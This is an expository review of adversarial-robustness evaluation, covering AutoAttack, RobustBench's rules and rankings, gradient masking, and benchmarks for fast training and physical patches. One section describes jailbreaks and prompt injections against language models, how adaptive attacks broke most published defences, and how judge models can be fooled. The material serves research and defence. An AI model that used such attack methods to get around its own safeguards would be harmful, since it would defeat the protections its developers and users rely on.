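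After 2018, designers increasingly attacked their own defences before publishing, but this didn't solve the problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented 13 defences from leading conferences, although the designers had attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy would have worked against all 13, but the necessary techniques were already well known, and the designers had not used them well enough. Testing one's own defence is difficult partly because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, an attacker needs only one method that works, whereas a defender has to show that no method does. A designer whose own attack fails may have found a robust defence or written a poor attack, and has a reason to prefer the first explanation.

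*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the whole period as a persistent cycle of proposed and broken defences. Adversarial training has held up, but it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on clean images, and does not protect against threat models it was not trained for.

### How AutoAttack works without tuning

Croce and Hein thought that evaluations kept failing because researchers had to adjust the attack for every new defence. Even groups that tried to follow published guidelines adjusted it badly. Croce and Hein therefore designed AutoAttack to need no adjustment. Two of its four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget so that it searches widely. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves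 the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it returns to the best image found so far and searches more finely around it.

One version of APGD uses cross-entropy. The other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss that Croce and Hein designed to be immune to changes of scale:

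DLR = −(correct class's score − best wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For the scores 5, 3 and 1, this gives −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the scores by 100 gives −200/400, which is still −0.5. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant that aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, instead of the highest loss within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that worsen the model's scores, using up to 5,000 queries and no gradients. Both have few settings, and the same values for these settings worked well across models and datasets. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds on it.

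Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 defences show why they combined such different methods. All figures are percentage accuracies under perturbation budgets of about 8/255.

| Defence | Clean images | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
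| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

The three gradient-based attacks give results within half a percentage point of each other on the adversarially trained model by Madry and colleagues. On each of the other models, at least one attack fails almost completely, and it is not always the same one.

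Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 deterministic models, and more than 10 points lower for 13 of them. For the one exception, it was within 0.03 points of the published figure, which had taken 180 restarts of a 200-step attack. Croce and Hein also tested nine randomised models and again found lower accuracy every time. For three of these, they averaged 20 gradients at every APGD step. They attacked the other six without averaging because the random component had little influence. They proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

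### RobustBench's three admission rules

Croce and colleagues admit a model to RobustBench only if they expect a standard suite such as AutoAttack to work on it.

The first rule is that a model must in general have non-zero gradients. Rounding the inputs makes the gradients zero, which disables gradient attacks, and attacks that use no gradients are usually weaker. BPDA would help, but someone must choose a suitable approximation for each defence, which is hard to standardise. Croce and colleagues also knew of no competitively robust defence based only on zero gradients, so they expected to lose little by excluding such defences.

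The second rule is that a model must give the same output each time it receives the same image. Attackers can often overcome randomness by averaging gradients, but not always. Randomness also makes robust accuracy ambiguous. A model that classifies each attacked image correctly on nine runs out of ten has an accuracy of 90% if the benchmark averages over runs, but an attacker who can submit the same image 50 times has a 99.5% chance of causing at least one error. Croce and colleagues still see value in randomness, since it can improve robustness and some mathematical proofs depend on it.

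The third rule excludes models that run an optimisation loop on each input. Computing gradients through the loop is very difficult or takes a huge amount of computation, and testing such defences usually requires several hand-written loss functions.

These rules make the scores more comparable, but they also exclude some types of defence. A good defence that uses randomness can't enter, so the leaderboard may give a biased picture of which ideas work. Croce and colleagues accept this limitation because they consider a reliable evaluation more important than an open one. They intend to relax the rules once reliable standard tests exist for the excluded types.

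### The dispute over automation

Tramèr and colleagues hold that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". AutoAttack looks like a counterexample, since it improved on nearly every published evaluation without being adapted to any defence. They replied that AutoAttack's record supports their view. Their best evidence was k-winners-take-all, the defence by Xiao and colleagues in the table above.

A k-winners-take-all network keeps only the k largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations survive, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the output nearby. The network nevertheless satisfies all three RobustBench rules. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 19%, while Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to 0%. They also did better than AutoAttack on ME-Net, a randomised defence, and on at least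 two other defences.

They also argue that AutoAttack is limited in scope. It works on ordinary classifiers, but five of the 13 defences they studied try to detect and reject adversarial images. An attacker then has to fool the classifier and the detector at the same time, and the hard part is finding a loss that captures both aims. They couldn't see how to automate that step.

They also explained how a designer could defeat AutoAttack on purpose, by starting with a defence on which FAB and Square Attack already fail and adding a rounding step to stop the two APGD attacks. The model would score well but be easy to break with BPDA. RobustBench would reject it for its zero gradients, but the designer could replace the rounding with a very steep smooth curve, whose gradients are not exactly zero but are probably little use to an attacker. The admission rules exclude some known ways of masking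 gradients but not all, as k-winners-take-all shows.

The two groups disagree less than this suggests. Tramèr and colleagues call AutoAttack a strong non-adaptive baseline. They note that most of the defences it has evaluated use adversarial training, which changes how a model learns but not how it processes an image, so an adaptive attack usually has nothing to adapt to. The leaderboard's figures are consistent with this. For the three leading CIFAR-10 entries in 2021, all adversarially trained, adding another attack to AutoAttack lowered accuracy by at most 0.06 points. The added attack was also general-purpose, so the small drop is weaker evidence of robustness than a failed attack by someone who had studied the models. Still, nobody has a specific reason to doubt these scores, whereas a defence with an unusual component gives an attacker something specific to target.

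RobustBench uses both fixed and adaptive attacks. Croce and colleagues invite anyone to submit an adaptive evaluation, partly to stop designers from adapting their defences to AutoAttack. The leaderboard shows the AutoAttack score in one column and the lowest accuracy anyone has found in another. AutoAttack also prints a warning when Square Attack does noticeably better than the gradient attacks, as it did on k-winners-take-all.

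This is a sensible compromise, but the second column depends on volunteers. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on outside evaluations, and according to Croce and colleagues it received too few. An entry's two scores are identical if nobody has tried to break it, but also if several groups have tried and failed, so a reader can't tell which happened.

### A noise-and-filter defence from June 2026

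A recent defence shows how much can depend on these details. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) puts a simple preprocessing step in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. The step adds random noise to every pixel value and then smooths the image many times with a bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels but gives less weight to those of a different colour, so edges stay sharp. The noise has a standard deviation of about 46 on the scale of 0 to 255, nearly six times the attacker's budget of 8.

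They report that their best model ranks second on AutoAttack and third overall compared with RobustBench entries, using about 35% of the training computation of the previous leading model. It scored 74.32%, against 73.71% for that model. But their model still uses noise at inference, so it would not qualify under RobustBench's second rule. Standard AutoAttack is also the wrong test for such a model, because it computes each gradient from one random draw.

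Stalder and colleagues therefore also ran the version of AutoAttack that averages over the noise. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for networks of increasing size or training time.

| Network | Filter passes (training/use) | No preprocessing, standard AutoAttack | Preprocessing, standard AutoAttack | Preprocessing, averaged AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4 | 10/50 | 58.28 | 67.24 | 62.36 |
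| WRN-28-10 | 10/50 | 61.60 | 68.56 | 63.68 |
| WRN-28-10 | 20/80 | 61.60 | 69.60 | 67.2 |
| WRN-28-10, longer training | 20/80 | 64.40 | 73.08 | 70.9 |
| WRN-82-12 | 20/100 | 71.41 | 74.32 | 73.00 |

In the second row, preprocessing seems to add 7.0 points under the standard attack but only 2.1 under the averaged one, so 70% of the apparent gain came from an attack that could not cope with the noise. The loss is smaller in the later rows. For the largest network, the averaged score of 73.00% is below the previous model's 73.71%, which probably explains why a model in second place on AutoAttack is third overall. (The 71.41% for this network without preprocessing comes from an earlier paper that used three times as much synthetic training data, so the comparison in the last row is only approximate.)

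Even the averaged scores may be too high. Stalder and colleagues do not report how many draws they used for the averaged AutoAttack. For EoTPGD, a separate averaged attack, they used two per step. Croce and Hein used 20, and in *DRIFT* accuracy was still falling at 20. Even two draws made a difference in Stalder and colleagues' experiments on a small network without adversarial training. Under a 10-step APGD attack, their best preprocessing gave 47.3% accuracy, about the same as the 48.1% from a fast form of adversarial training. Under EoTPGD, preprocessing fell to 30.8% and adversarial training to 40.3%. EoTPGD took 50 steps, which explains why the deterministic, adversarially trained model also lost accuracy, but the gap between the two defences grew from 0.8 to 9.5 points.

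Stalder and colleagues also wrote an attack against their own defence. It computes gradients on filtered images without the added noise. They reason that because the noise averages to zero, the filtered image without noise is the average output of the preprocessing. This would be exact for a linear filter, but a bilateral filter is not linear, because its weights depend on colour differences that the noise changes. The attack therefore uses an approximation of unknown quality. BPDA shows that rough approximations can be good enough, but nobody has checked whether a better one would make this attack succeed more often.

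On the smaller networks, preprocessing raised accuracy by at least 5.5 points under each of four attacks at the standard budget, including the tailored one. At larger budgets, much of this advantage disappeared under the tailored attack, and Stalder and colleagues suspect that the lost part came from gradient masking by the filter. They conclude that a substantial part of the remaining gain is real robustness. That is plausible, but gaps of less than a point are weak evidence for second or third place. A more convincing test would combine BPDA for the filter with averaging over the noise, and increase the number of draws until accuracy stopped falling.

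### Fixed prompt sets for language models

Much adversarial research now concerns language models that hold conversations or act on a user's behalf. A jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction, hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page, that makes the model act against the user's wishes.

JailbreakBench is a public benchmark for jailbreaks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes it as containing 100 kinds of harmful behaviour, ten in each of ten categories, chosen with reference to OpenAI's usage policies. A tester runs an attack to elicit each behaviour, and another language model, Llama-3-70B, judges whether the attack succeeded. The benchmark reports the attack success rate, the average number of queries and the amount of text the attack needed. HarmBench,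 which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2024, also uses a fixed set of harmful behaviours and a language model as judge.

Fixing the behaviours is much less of a problem than fixing the attacks. With a fixed list of behaviours, as with the original images in CIFAR-10, an attacker can still search for a new input for every model. If testers reuse a stored set of successful attack prompts, a designer can train the model to refuse those prompts and others like them. The success rate may then drop to zero even though slightly different attacks still work.

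The small number of behaviours also limits what a good score can show. If an attack fails on all 100 behaviours, its true success rate on similar requests could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. This limit applies only to the attack the tester ran. In October 2025, adaptive attacks on 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original evaluations had found success rates near zero.

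### Whether language-model robustness can be measured

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that such results reflect a deeper problem. Their co-authors include Carlini and Tramèr, who had spent years breaking image defences. They say a decade of work has left even the simple problem of small pixel changes largely unsolved, and that the problems that have replaced it are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

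An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong and the change is within the budget. For attacks that make a language model produce harmful text, success is harder to judge because "harmful" has no comparable definition, and people without specialist knowledge find it hard to tell whether dangerous-looking instructions would work. These attacks also have no natural budget. A small pixel limit makes sense for images because the correct label depends on the picture, so replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack. A language model should refuse to give certain information whatever the user writes, so researchers usually allow any input, and some also allow the attacker to retrain the model. However, not every input that leads to harmful text reveals a weakness, since a user can supply the harmful text and ask the model to repeat it.

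Searching for attacks is also harder on language models than on image classifiers. Pixel values can change gradually, but text consists of separate words or word fragments, so gradients give much poorer guidance. Attacks usually aim at a substitute goal, such as making the model begin its answer by agreeing to the request. According to Rando and colleagues, people still find worse failures by hand than automated methods do. AutoAttack's main premise, that a program can search well enough to give a useful estimate of the worst case, therefore doesn't hold for language models.

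Gradient masking is also a problem for models that are supposed to stay safe even after an attacker retrains them, and it is harder to rule out there. The evaluator must check that the gradient with respect to the model's parameters is useful, whereas for an image classifier the gradient to check is with respect to the input. The parameter gradient can have a thousand times as many dimensions, and the attack has many more settings that the evaluator can get wrong.

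Scoring also introduces errors. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless, and attackers can sometimes fool the judge. A defence can also miss the same harmful answers as the judge. If an attack produces 40 harmful answers to 100 requests and the judge recognises 30 of them, a defence that filters answers with a similar model will block those 30 and let the other 10 through. The measured success rate falls from 30% to 0%, but the true rate falls only from 40% to 10%. A defence can also reach 0% by refusing everything, so a benchmark needs a measure of usefulness, which is hard to define for a system that people use for almost anything. Companies often update their models without announcing it, so another group may be unable to repeat the test.

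The case is weaker for prompt injection. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker's goal is often clear, such as getting the model to send an email, and that some benchmarks can check directly whether the model did it. The remaining difficulties are the unlimited range of attacks and the work of building realistic simulated environments.

They also answer several objections, including that the field has become harder because it has finally turned from artificial puzzles to real security. They partly agree, and think demonstrating a real vulnerability is worthwhile even when nobody can measure the harm precisely. But for scientific understanding, they recommend narrow problems with exact rules, such as jailbreaks that may add only a prefix of fixed length. They see little hope for the general problem if researchers can't make progress on these narrow ones.

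Rando and colleagues also argue that it is difficult to establish that a model will never give away forbidden information, because an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions. This difficulty remains even though preventing a few forbidden outputs might seem easier than classifying every possible image correctly. Another proposal is to surround the model with filters and monitoring, and to keep some details secret. They accept that this protects users in practice, but it also prevents outside researchers from testing the system thoroughly.

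The most direct objection is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues concede that this may generally be true, but they attribute it to fewer failures in typical use and see little improvement in the worst case. Their subtitle, "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress", goes further than their argument. They make a strong case that current benchmarks can't establish progress, but if nobody can measure the worst case reliably, it may have improved without anyone being able to show it. An attack that takes an expert weeks instead of minutes is still an attack, but the difference matters for many real systems, and a benchmark that records only success or failure would miss it.

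## How a shared leaderboard steers research

A leaderboard can influence which results researchers try to get. Any reviewer will recognise a new top score as an achievement, but a group that studies a new threat model must first convince reviewers that the problem matters. RobustBench's ranking for CIFAR-10 under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is a good place to look for this influence because it is the site's largest adversarial ranking, and copies from late 2020 and April 2026 show how it changed.

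### The ranking in 2020 and 2026

In late 2020, RobustBench ranked 45 defences. A network by Gowal and colleagues led with 65.87% robust accuracy. The adversarially trained model by Madry and colleagues, whose claims had survived the adaptive attacks of 2018, ranked 29th with 44.04%. The bottom four scored 1.35% or less, although each classified 89% to 94% of clean images correctly. Two of them had appeared at major conferences, ICCV 2019 and ICLR 2020.

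By April 2026, the ranking had 98 defences, and the leader scored 73.71%, almost 8 points more than the leader in 2020. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes how the leading model was trained. RobustBench listed no entry from after 2024, but this may only mean that the maintainers stopped adding entries. When Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, checked the site's code in August 2025, the last change was from March of that year.

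### What raised the top score

Researchers can raise their leaderboard score with a better training algorithm, a larger network or more training images. Record-setting entries often combined more than one of these changes, but some entries differ from each other mainly in one.

We can isolate the effect of the training algorithm by comparing only entries that use the network WideResNet-34-10 (34 layers, ten times the basic width) and no added images. The best of these scored 44.04% in 2018, 53.08% in 2019, 56.17% in late 2020 and 58.04% by 2026. Better algorithms therefore added about 12 points up to late 2020 and only 1.9 points after that.

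Most of the later gains come from larger networks and added images. The table shows robust accuracy in percent from RobustBench, and each row comes from one paper. ResNet-18 is the smallest of the three networks and WideResNet-70-16 is the largest.

| Added training images | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2020) | – | – | 57.14 |
| Real images (2020) | – | 62.76 | 65.87 |
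| 1 million synthetic (2021) | 56.66 | 60.73 | 64.20 |
| 100 million synthetic (2021) | 58.50 | 63.38 | 66.10 |
| 20 or 50 million synthetic, newer generator (2023) | – | 67.31 | 70.69 |

Moving from the middle network to the largest adds about 3 points in every row that has both, though in the last row the larger network also had more images (50 million against 20 million). Adding real images to the largest network gained 8.7 points in 2020. Size helps much less without added images. In the same paper, WideResNet-34-20 scored 56.82% without them, only 0.3 points below the much larger WideResNet-70-16. The quality of synthetic images seems to matter more than their number, since the 2023 entries scored about 4 points higher than the 2021 entries while using at most half as many images.

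The site marks these synthetic-image entries "no" in its extra-data column, presumably because the image generators were trained only on CIFAR-10's training set. A note under each title gives the number of synthetic images, but a reader who filters by the column will compare models trained on 50,000 images with models trained on hundreds of millions.

Bartoldson and colleagues studied these effects systematically. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images from generators of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the results. For synthetic images as good as real ones, it is

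L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where L is the loss on the attacked test set, N the number of parameters and D the number of training images. A, B, α and β are fitted constants, and E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images. Poorer images raise both B and E.

According to the formula, the previous record holder was too large for the number of images it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, using the same computation. It scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. They then reached 73.71% by using more computation and 300 million synthetic images.

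### A ceiling near 90%

The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. That is about a billion times the computation in Bartoldson and colleagues' largest run. The exact ceiling is therefore very uncertain, so they looked for separate evidence that one exists.

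Bartoldson and colleagues asked three team members and GPT-4 to classify the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Assuming the three people would have classified all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four classified it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, meaning they no longer showed the labelled object. For 39% of these, at least two of the three people chose the same wrong class as the model.

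RobustBench limits perturbations to sizes small enough that the correct label should never change. If Bartoldson and colleagues are right, this assumption fails for 727 images, about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set, and a model could get a perfect score only by labeling some images as horses when people see something else. Excluding those 727 images raises their model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The study was small, and its participants were not independent. Some of the images were also hard even without an attack, since the model got 632 of the 2,629 wrong when they were unaltered. Because the team looked for invalid images only among the model's errors, removing them could only raise its score. The corrected figure suggests that the label problem is real, but other entries would need the same correction before anyone could use it to rank them.

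### What a one-point gain shows

As records become more expensive, cheap ways to improve an existing leader become attractive. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, present one that needs no retraining. They take a finished network and insert an extra operation before its activation functions. For each channel (a group of internal values that respond to the same pattern), they compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training images. The operation then changes each value a as follows:

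- if |a − μ| ≤ α·σ, replace a with μ
- otherwise, leave a unchanged

With α = 0.25, this would flatten about 20% of the values in a normally distributed channel. Amini and colleagues reason that values close to the mean carry little information, so removing their variation barely affects ordinary accuracy but gives an attacker less to exploit. In the paper's first version, they applied the method to a leading model with 71.07% robust accuracy and then measured 72.08% with AutoAttack.

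A gain of one point, or 100 images, is more than chance would normally produce. For instance, if the operation had corrected 200 wrong predictions and made 99 correct ones wrong, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.17 points. Tuning α to the test images does not explain the gain either. Among the eight values in the paper's table, 0.25 gave the highest accuracy on the test images and 0.20 on the training images. Under APGD with the cross-entropy loss, test accuracy differs by only 0.22 points between these two values.

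The problem is that the new operation is flat around the mean, so its gradient is zero there. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that it masks gradients, but they respond that the modified models also did better under black-box attacks, and that an adaptive attack with full knowledge of the operation lowered accuracy only slightly. However, RobustBench lists a much lower accuracy under APGD combined with BPDA, which replaces the flat steps with a usable slope.

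| Modified model | Before the change | After, AutoAttack | After, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| Stable neural ODE on WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

The last row is a 2021 defence that adds a neural ODE to a trained network, and adversarial images computed against the unmodified network were enough to remove its gain. All three modified models ended up with lower robust accuracy than the models they were supposed to improve. This doesn't prove that the additions did harm, because the "before" figures are also only upper limits, but it leaves no evidence that they helped. RobustBench's automatic warning marks the AutoAttack result for the neural ODE model as potentially unreliable, but not the results for the two MeanSparse models.

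A one-point gain is more convincing when it comes from training alone. The 79-million-parameter network of Bartoldson and colleagues beat its predecessor by 0.9 points with an ordinary architecture, which had no new components that could make AutoAttack less effective.

RobustBench ranks models by their lowest known accuracy, which puts the 75.28% model in second place. Later authors may still copy the higher figure. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calls this model the most robust on CIFAR-10 and gives its score as 75.28%.

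### Does the ranking direct effort?

The argument that a leaderboard steers research assumes that researchers prefer problems with an accepted score, because a better score is easy to explain and publish. The score covers only one threat model, so researchers concentrate on it, even if others matter more in practice. *Auto-ART* criticizes the field's "single-norm tunnel vision".

The premise about researchers' preferences is plausible but hard to demonstrate. Amini and colleagues listed new records on four RobustBench rankings first among their contributions, so they evidently expected readers to care about records. We can't tell from this what they would have worked on without the rankings.

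The score is narrow. Each ranking fixes the dataset, the distance measure and the perturbation budget, and gives no credit for proven robustness. One network in the 2026 table comes with a mathematical proof of robustness for 32.24% of the test images, and AutoAttack could lower its accuracy only to 32.64%. It ranks 92nd, below dozens of models with no such proof. Few people would want to use it, because its accuracy on clean images is only 44.73%, but a designer who cares about rank has little reason to work on proofs.

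It is less clear that the leaderboard caused researchers to concentrate on this problem. They may study small changes to small images because the rules are exact, gradients are available, and a basic experiment needs little computing power. In that case, they would have chosen the problem even without a leaderboard.

The dates support the tractability explanation. More than 2,000 papers on adversarial robustness already existed when RobustBench was new, and Croce and colleagues started with the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 (ordinary straight-line) distances between images because these were the most studied. The balance between the two has hardly changed since. The ℓ∞ ranking held 45 of the 53 defences (85%) in the site's two CIFAR-10 rankings in late 2020, and 98 of 118 (83%) by 2026. If the larger ranking had been drawing researchers away from the smaller one, its share should have grown. However, these counts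 include only the defences the maintainers collected, and the wider literature may have developed differently.

Tractability alone does not explain why the field settled on a budget of 8/255, since 7/255 or 9/255 would be just as easy to work with. The agreement must come from convention. Croce and colleagues took their budgets from earlier papers, which suggests that researchers can gravitate to a shared budget even before anyone builds a leaderboard around it.

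Publication counts could separate the two explanations if they included a comparison group. The ℓ1 measure, which caps the sum of all pixel changes, is mathematically close to ℓ2, but RobustBench began with rankings for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 only. One could count papers on each for several years before and after the launch and calculate

leaderboard effect = (growth in ℓ2 papers) − (growth in ℓ1 papers)

with growth in percent. If tractability is all that matters, the result should be near zero. If the leaderboard steers research, ℓ2 should have pulled ahead after 2020 but not before.

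Citations could show whether researchers who switched to the standard budget give RobustBench as the reason, and whether papers of similar quality are cited less if they use another threat model. The lack of recent entries allows another test. If the leaderboard steers research and the site stays inactive, work on 8/255 should decline faster than work on equally tractable problems that never had a ranking. Many researchers have moved to language models, which would affect both groups, so the comparison matters more than the decline alone.

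On the evidence so far, the leaderboard probably did not draw researchers to this problem, but it may well help keep them working on it. Its influence on how they work is easier to see. Anyone can quickly download a leading model, add a component and run AutoAttack, and at least three entries that did so gained points that they later lost.

### What the leaderboard has made possible

The convenience of a shared leaderboard has large benefits. Before RobustBench, readers had to compare results that each group had measured with its own attacks. Competitions at the NeurIPS conference in 2017 and 2018 had deadlines, so they recorded only the best defences at the time. Croce and colleagues keep the RobustBench ranking open and test every submitted model themselves. The 2020 table showed that several published defences had almost no robustness, which readers could not have known from the original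 papers.

They also distribute more than 80 of the trained models, which researchers can load with one line of code. Researchers who design a new attack can therefore test it on many defences, rather than the two that were usual before. Others can skip training. Amini and colleagues, for example, needed only 102 seconds to compute the means and standard deviations for one CIFAR-10 network.

Critics of small-perturbation research often say that real attackers do not limit themselves to tiny pixel changes. Croce and colleagues accept that robustness to such changes is necessary but not sufficient. They add that it is useful outside security, for example in adapting a trained model to a new task or interpreting what a model has learned. These uses are a good reason to keep the ranking but a weaker reason to devote so much of the field's effort to it, because a model can serve them well without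 having the highest robust accuracy.

### Strong attacks on small pictures

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), Lorenz and colleagues found that simple detectors catch nearly all AutoAttack images at a budget of 8/255. They question that budget and doubt that results on low-resolution images like those in CIFAR-10 carry over to larger ones. The human study by Bartoldson and colleagues also supports the concern about the budget, because a budget that changes what people see is too large for a test of imperceptible attacks.

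Adaptive attacks have broken several published detectors, so detection is not a complete answer. RobustBench also has an ImageNet ranking, which uses larger images and a perturbation budget of 4/255, half that of the CIFAR-10 ranking. But Bunzel counts only 30 models in it, compared with 98 for CIFAR-10.

### Unequal training budgets

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, argue that leaderboards make it hard to tell whether a gain comes from a better algorithm or from a larger network, longer training or more synthetic data. They study fast adversarial training, which aims for as much robustness as possible from little computation. To make the comparison fair, they rewrote more than 20 methods in one codebase and trained them all on the same network, a ResNet-18, for 100 epochs without added images. They used 1,000 held-out training images to choose checkpoints and repeated every run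 three times. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results.

| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 85.35 | 44.33 | 6,954 |
| PGD training, averaged weights | 82.36 | 50.49 | 7,027 |
| NuAT | 80.98 | 50.10 | 2,937 |
| LIET | 80.68 | 49.99 | 2,605 |
| FGSM, random start | 77.66 | 43.09 | 1,902 |
| ELLE | 77.78 | 32.46 | 2,943 |

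Averaging weights during training adds 6.2 points to ordinary PGD training. That is more than three times the gain from algorithms on WideResNet-34-10 after 2020, so a new method that uses weight averaging will easily beat an old one that does not.

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training with much less computation. NuAT and LIET surpass plain PGD training, but they, like the other fast methods, use averaged weights, which plain PGD training does not. Against PGD training with averaged weights, NuAT is 0.4 points behind and LIET 0.5. Coming that close in about 40% of the time is still useful. Even in a benchmark built for fair comparison, though, the conclusion depends on which baseline the reader picks.

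The repeated runs revealed a risk of collapse that a leaderboard would not show if a group submitted only its best run. ELLE's three AutoAttack scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is consistent with two runs near 47% and one near 3%. The same runs averaged 50.74% under ten-step PGD.

RobustBench partly addresses the criticism by listing each entry's architecture and letting readers search by it, which made the comparisons by network size above possible. Pan and Yao also warn that very large synthetic datasets may blur the distinction between training and test images and inflate scores. They exclude such data from their own experiments, so they do not measure this effect. Their stricter rules also have a drawback, because the best method for a small network trained on 50,000 images may not be the best for a large network trained on 300 million.

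### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, and Bunzel argues that robustness papers obscure the size of this loss. They report the robust model's clean accuracy but rarely that of a comparable ordinary model. He compared the clean accuracy of the 186 models in four RobustBench rankings with that of several ordinary models. The 98 models in the main CIFAR-10 ranking average 87.49% clean accuracy, 12.0 points below the best ordinary model and 7.6 points below ordinary models of matching architecture.

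The first comparison exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust, because the best ordinary model, at 99.50%, also has a better architecture. The second is fairer, but exact matches were available for only 41 of the 98 models. For WideResNet-70-16, Bunzel used the accuracy of a smaller, related network, 95.34%, and the robust version from 2023 scores only 2.1 points lower. However, that version was trained with 50 million synthetic images. An ordinary network of the same size trained with the same images would probably score above 95.34%, so the true loss of accuracy is likely to be larger.

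The loss of clean accuracy is visible on the RobustBench leaderboard itself, which lists clean accuracy beside robust accuracy for every model. Its last row is an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 with 94.78% clean accuracy, while the most robust entry with that architecture has 92.16%. Competition for robust accuracy has not lowered the leader's clean accuracy, which was 91.10% in 2020 and is 93.68% now.

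Robust models lose more accuracy on harder tasks. Compared with non-robust models of exactly the same architecture, they lose an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. On ImageNet they lose 8.5 points, even though the attacker has only half the budget. Anyone who judges this loss from the CIFAR-10 ranking, which has the most entries, will therefore tend to underestimate it for more demanding uses.

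## Realism in benchmarks for physical patches

RobustBench lets the attacker edit the image file directly. Someone who wants to fool a camera on a road has to print a pattern and stick it to an object, and the printer, weather and viewing angle all change how the pattern appears in the image. A benchmark for physical patches needs to reproduce these effects well enough for attacks and defences to score roughly as they would outdoors.

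Researchers test patches in four ways. They can print a patch and photograph it, which captures the real physics but is slow and impossible to repeat exactly. They can use a simulator, which gives complete control over the scene but produces computer-generated images. They can paste the patch onto a real photograph as a flat shape, which takes a fraction of a second but ignores the scene's light and perspective. Or they can estimate how the target object in a real photograph is tilted and lit, then render the patch to match.

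### Printed patches in APRICOT

The 60 patches in the APRICOT dataset cover ten target objects, such as an apple, a clock and a person, with a round and a square version for each of three detectors. Braunegg and colleagues printed them 10 inches wide on matte card and gave three each to 20 volunteers, who photographed them with their phones in at least five public places. An attack succeeds if the detector reports any object where the patch is, but a targeted attack succeeds only if that object is the one the patch was made to produce.

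For comparison, Braunegg and colleagues pasted each patch into 15 ordinary photographs at random positions and sizes. The table gives success rates in percent for each detector against the patches made for it.

| Detector | Targeted, pasted | Targeted, printed | Any object, pasted | Any object, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50 | 17 | 89 | 43 |
| RetinaNet | 39 | 3 | 78 | 29 |
| SSD | 23 | 6 | 70 | 20 |

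Printed patches succeeded less often than pasted ones, but they also took up less of the image. The pasted patches covered 5% to 25% of the image, while the printed ones typically covered about 2% of the photograph. For Faster R-CNN, the patch covered less than a tenth of the image in 333 of the 344 photographs, compared with a third of the pasted images. Among patches that small, the printed ones had the higher targeted success rate, 15% against 7%. So the fall from 50% to 17% mostly reflects how far away people stood. The loss from printing is clearer when any object counts as a success. Small pasted patches then succeeded in 80% of cases and small printed ones in 41%, though the printed patches were still smaller on average.

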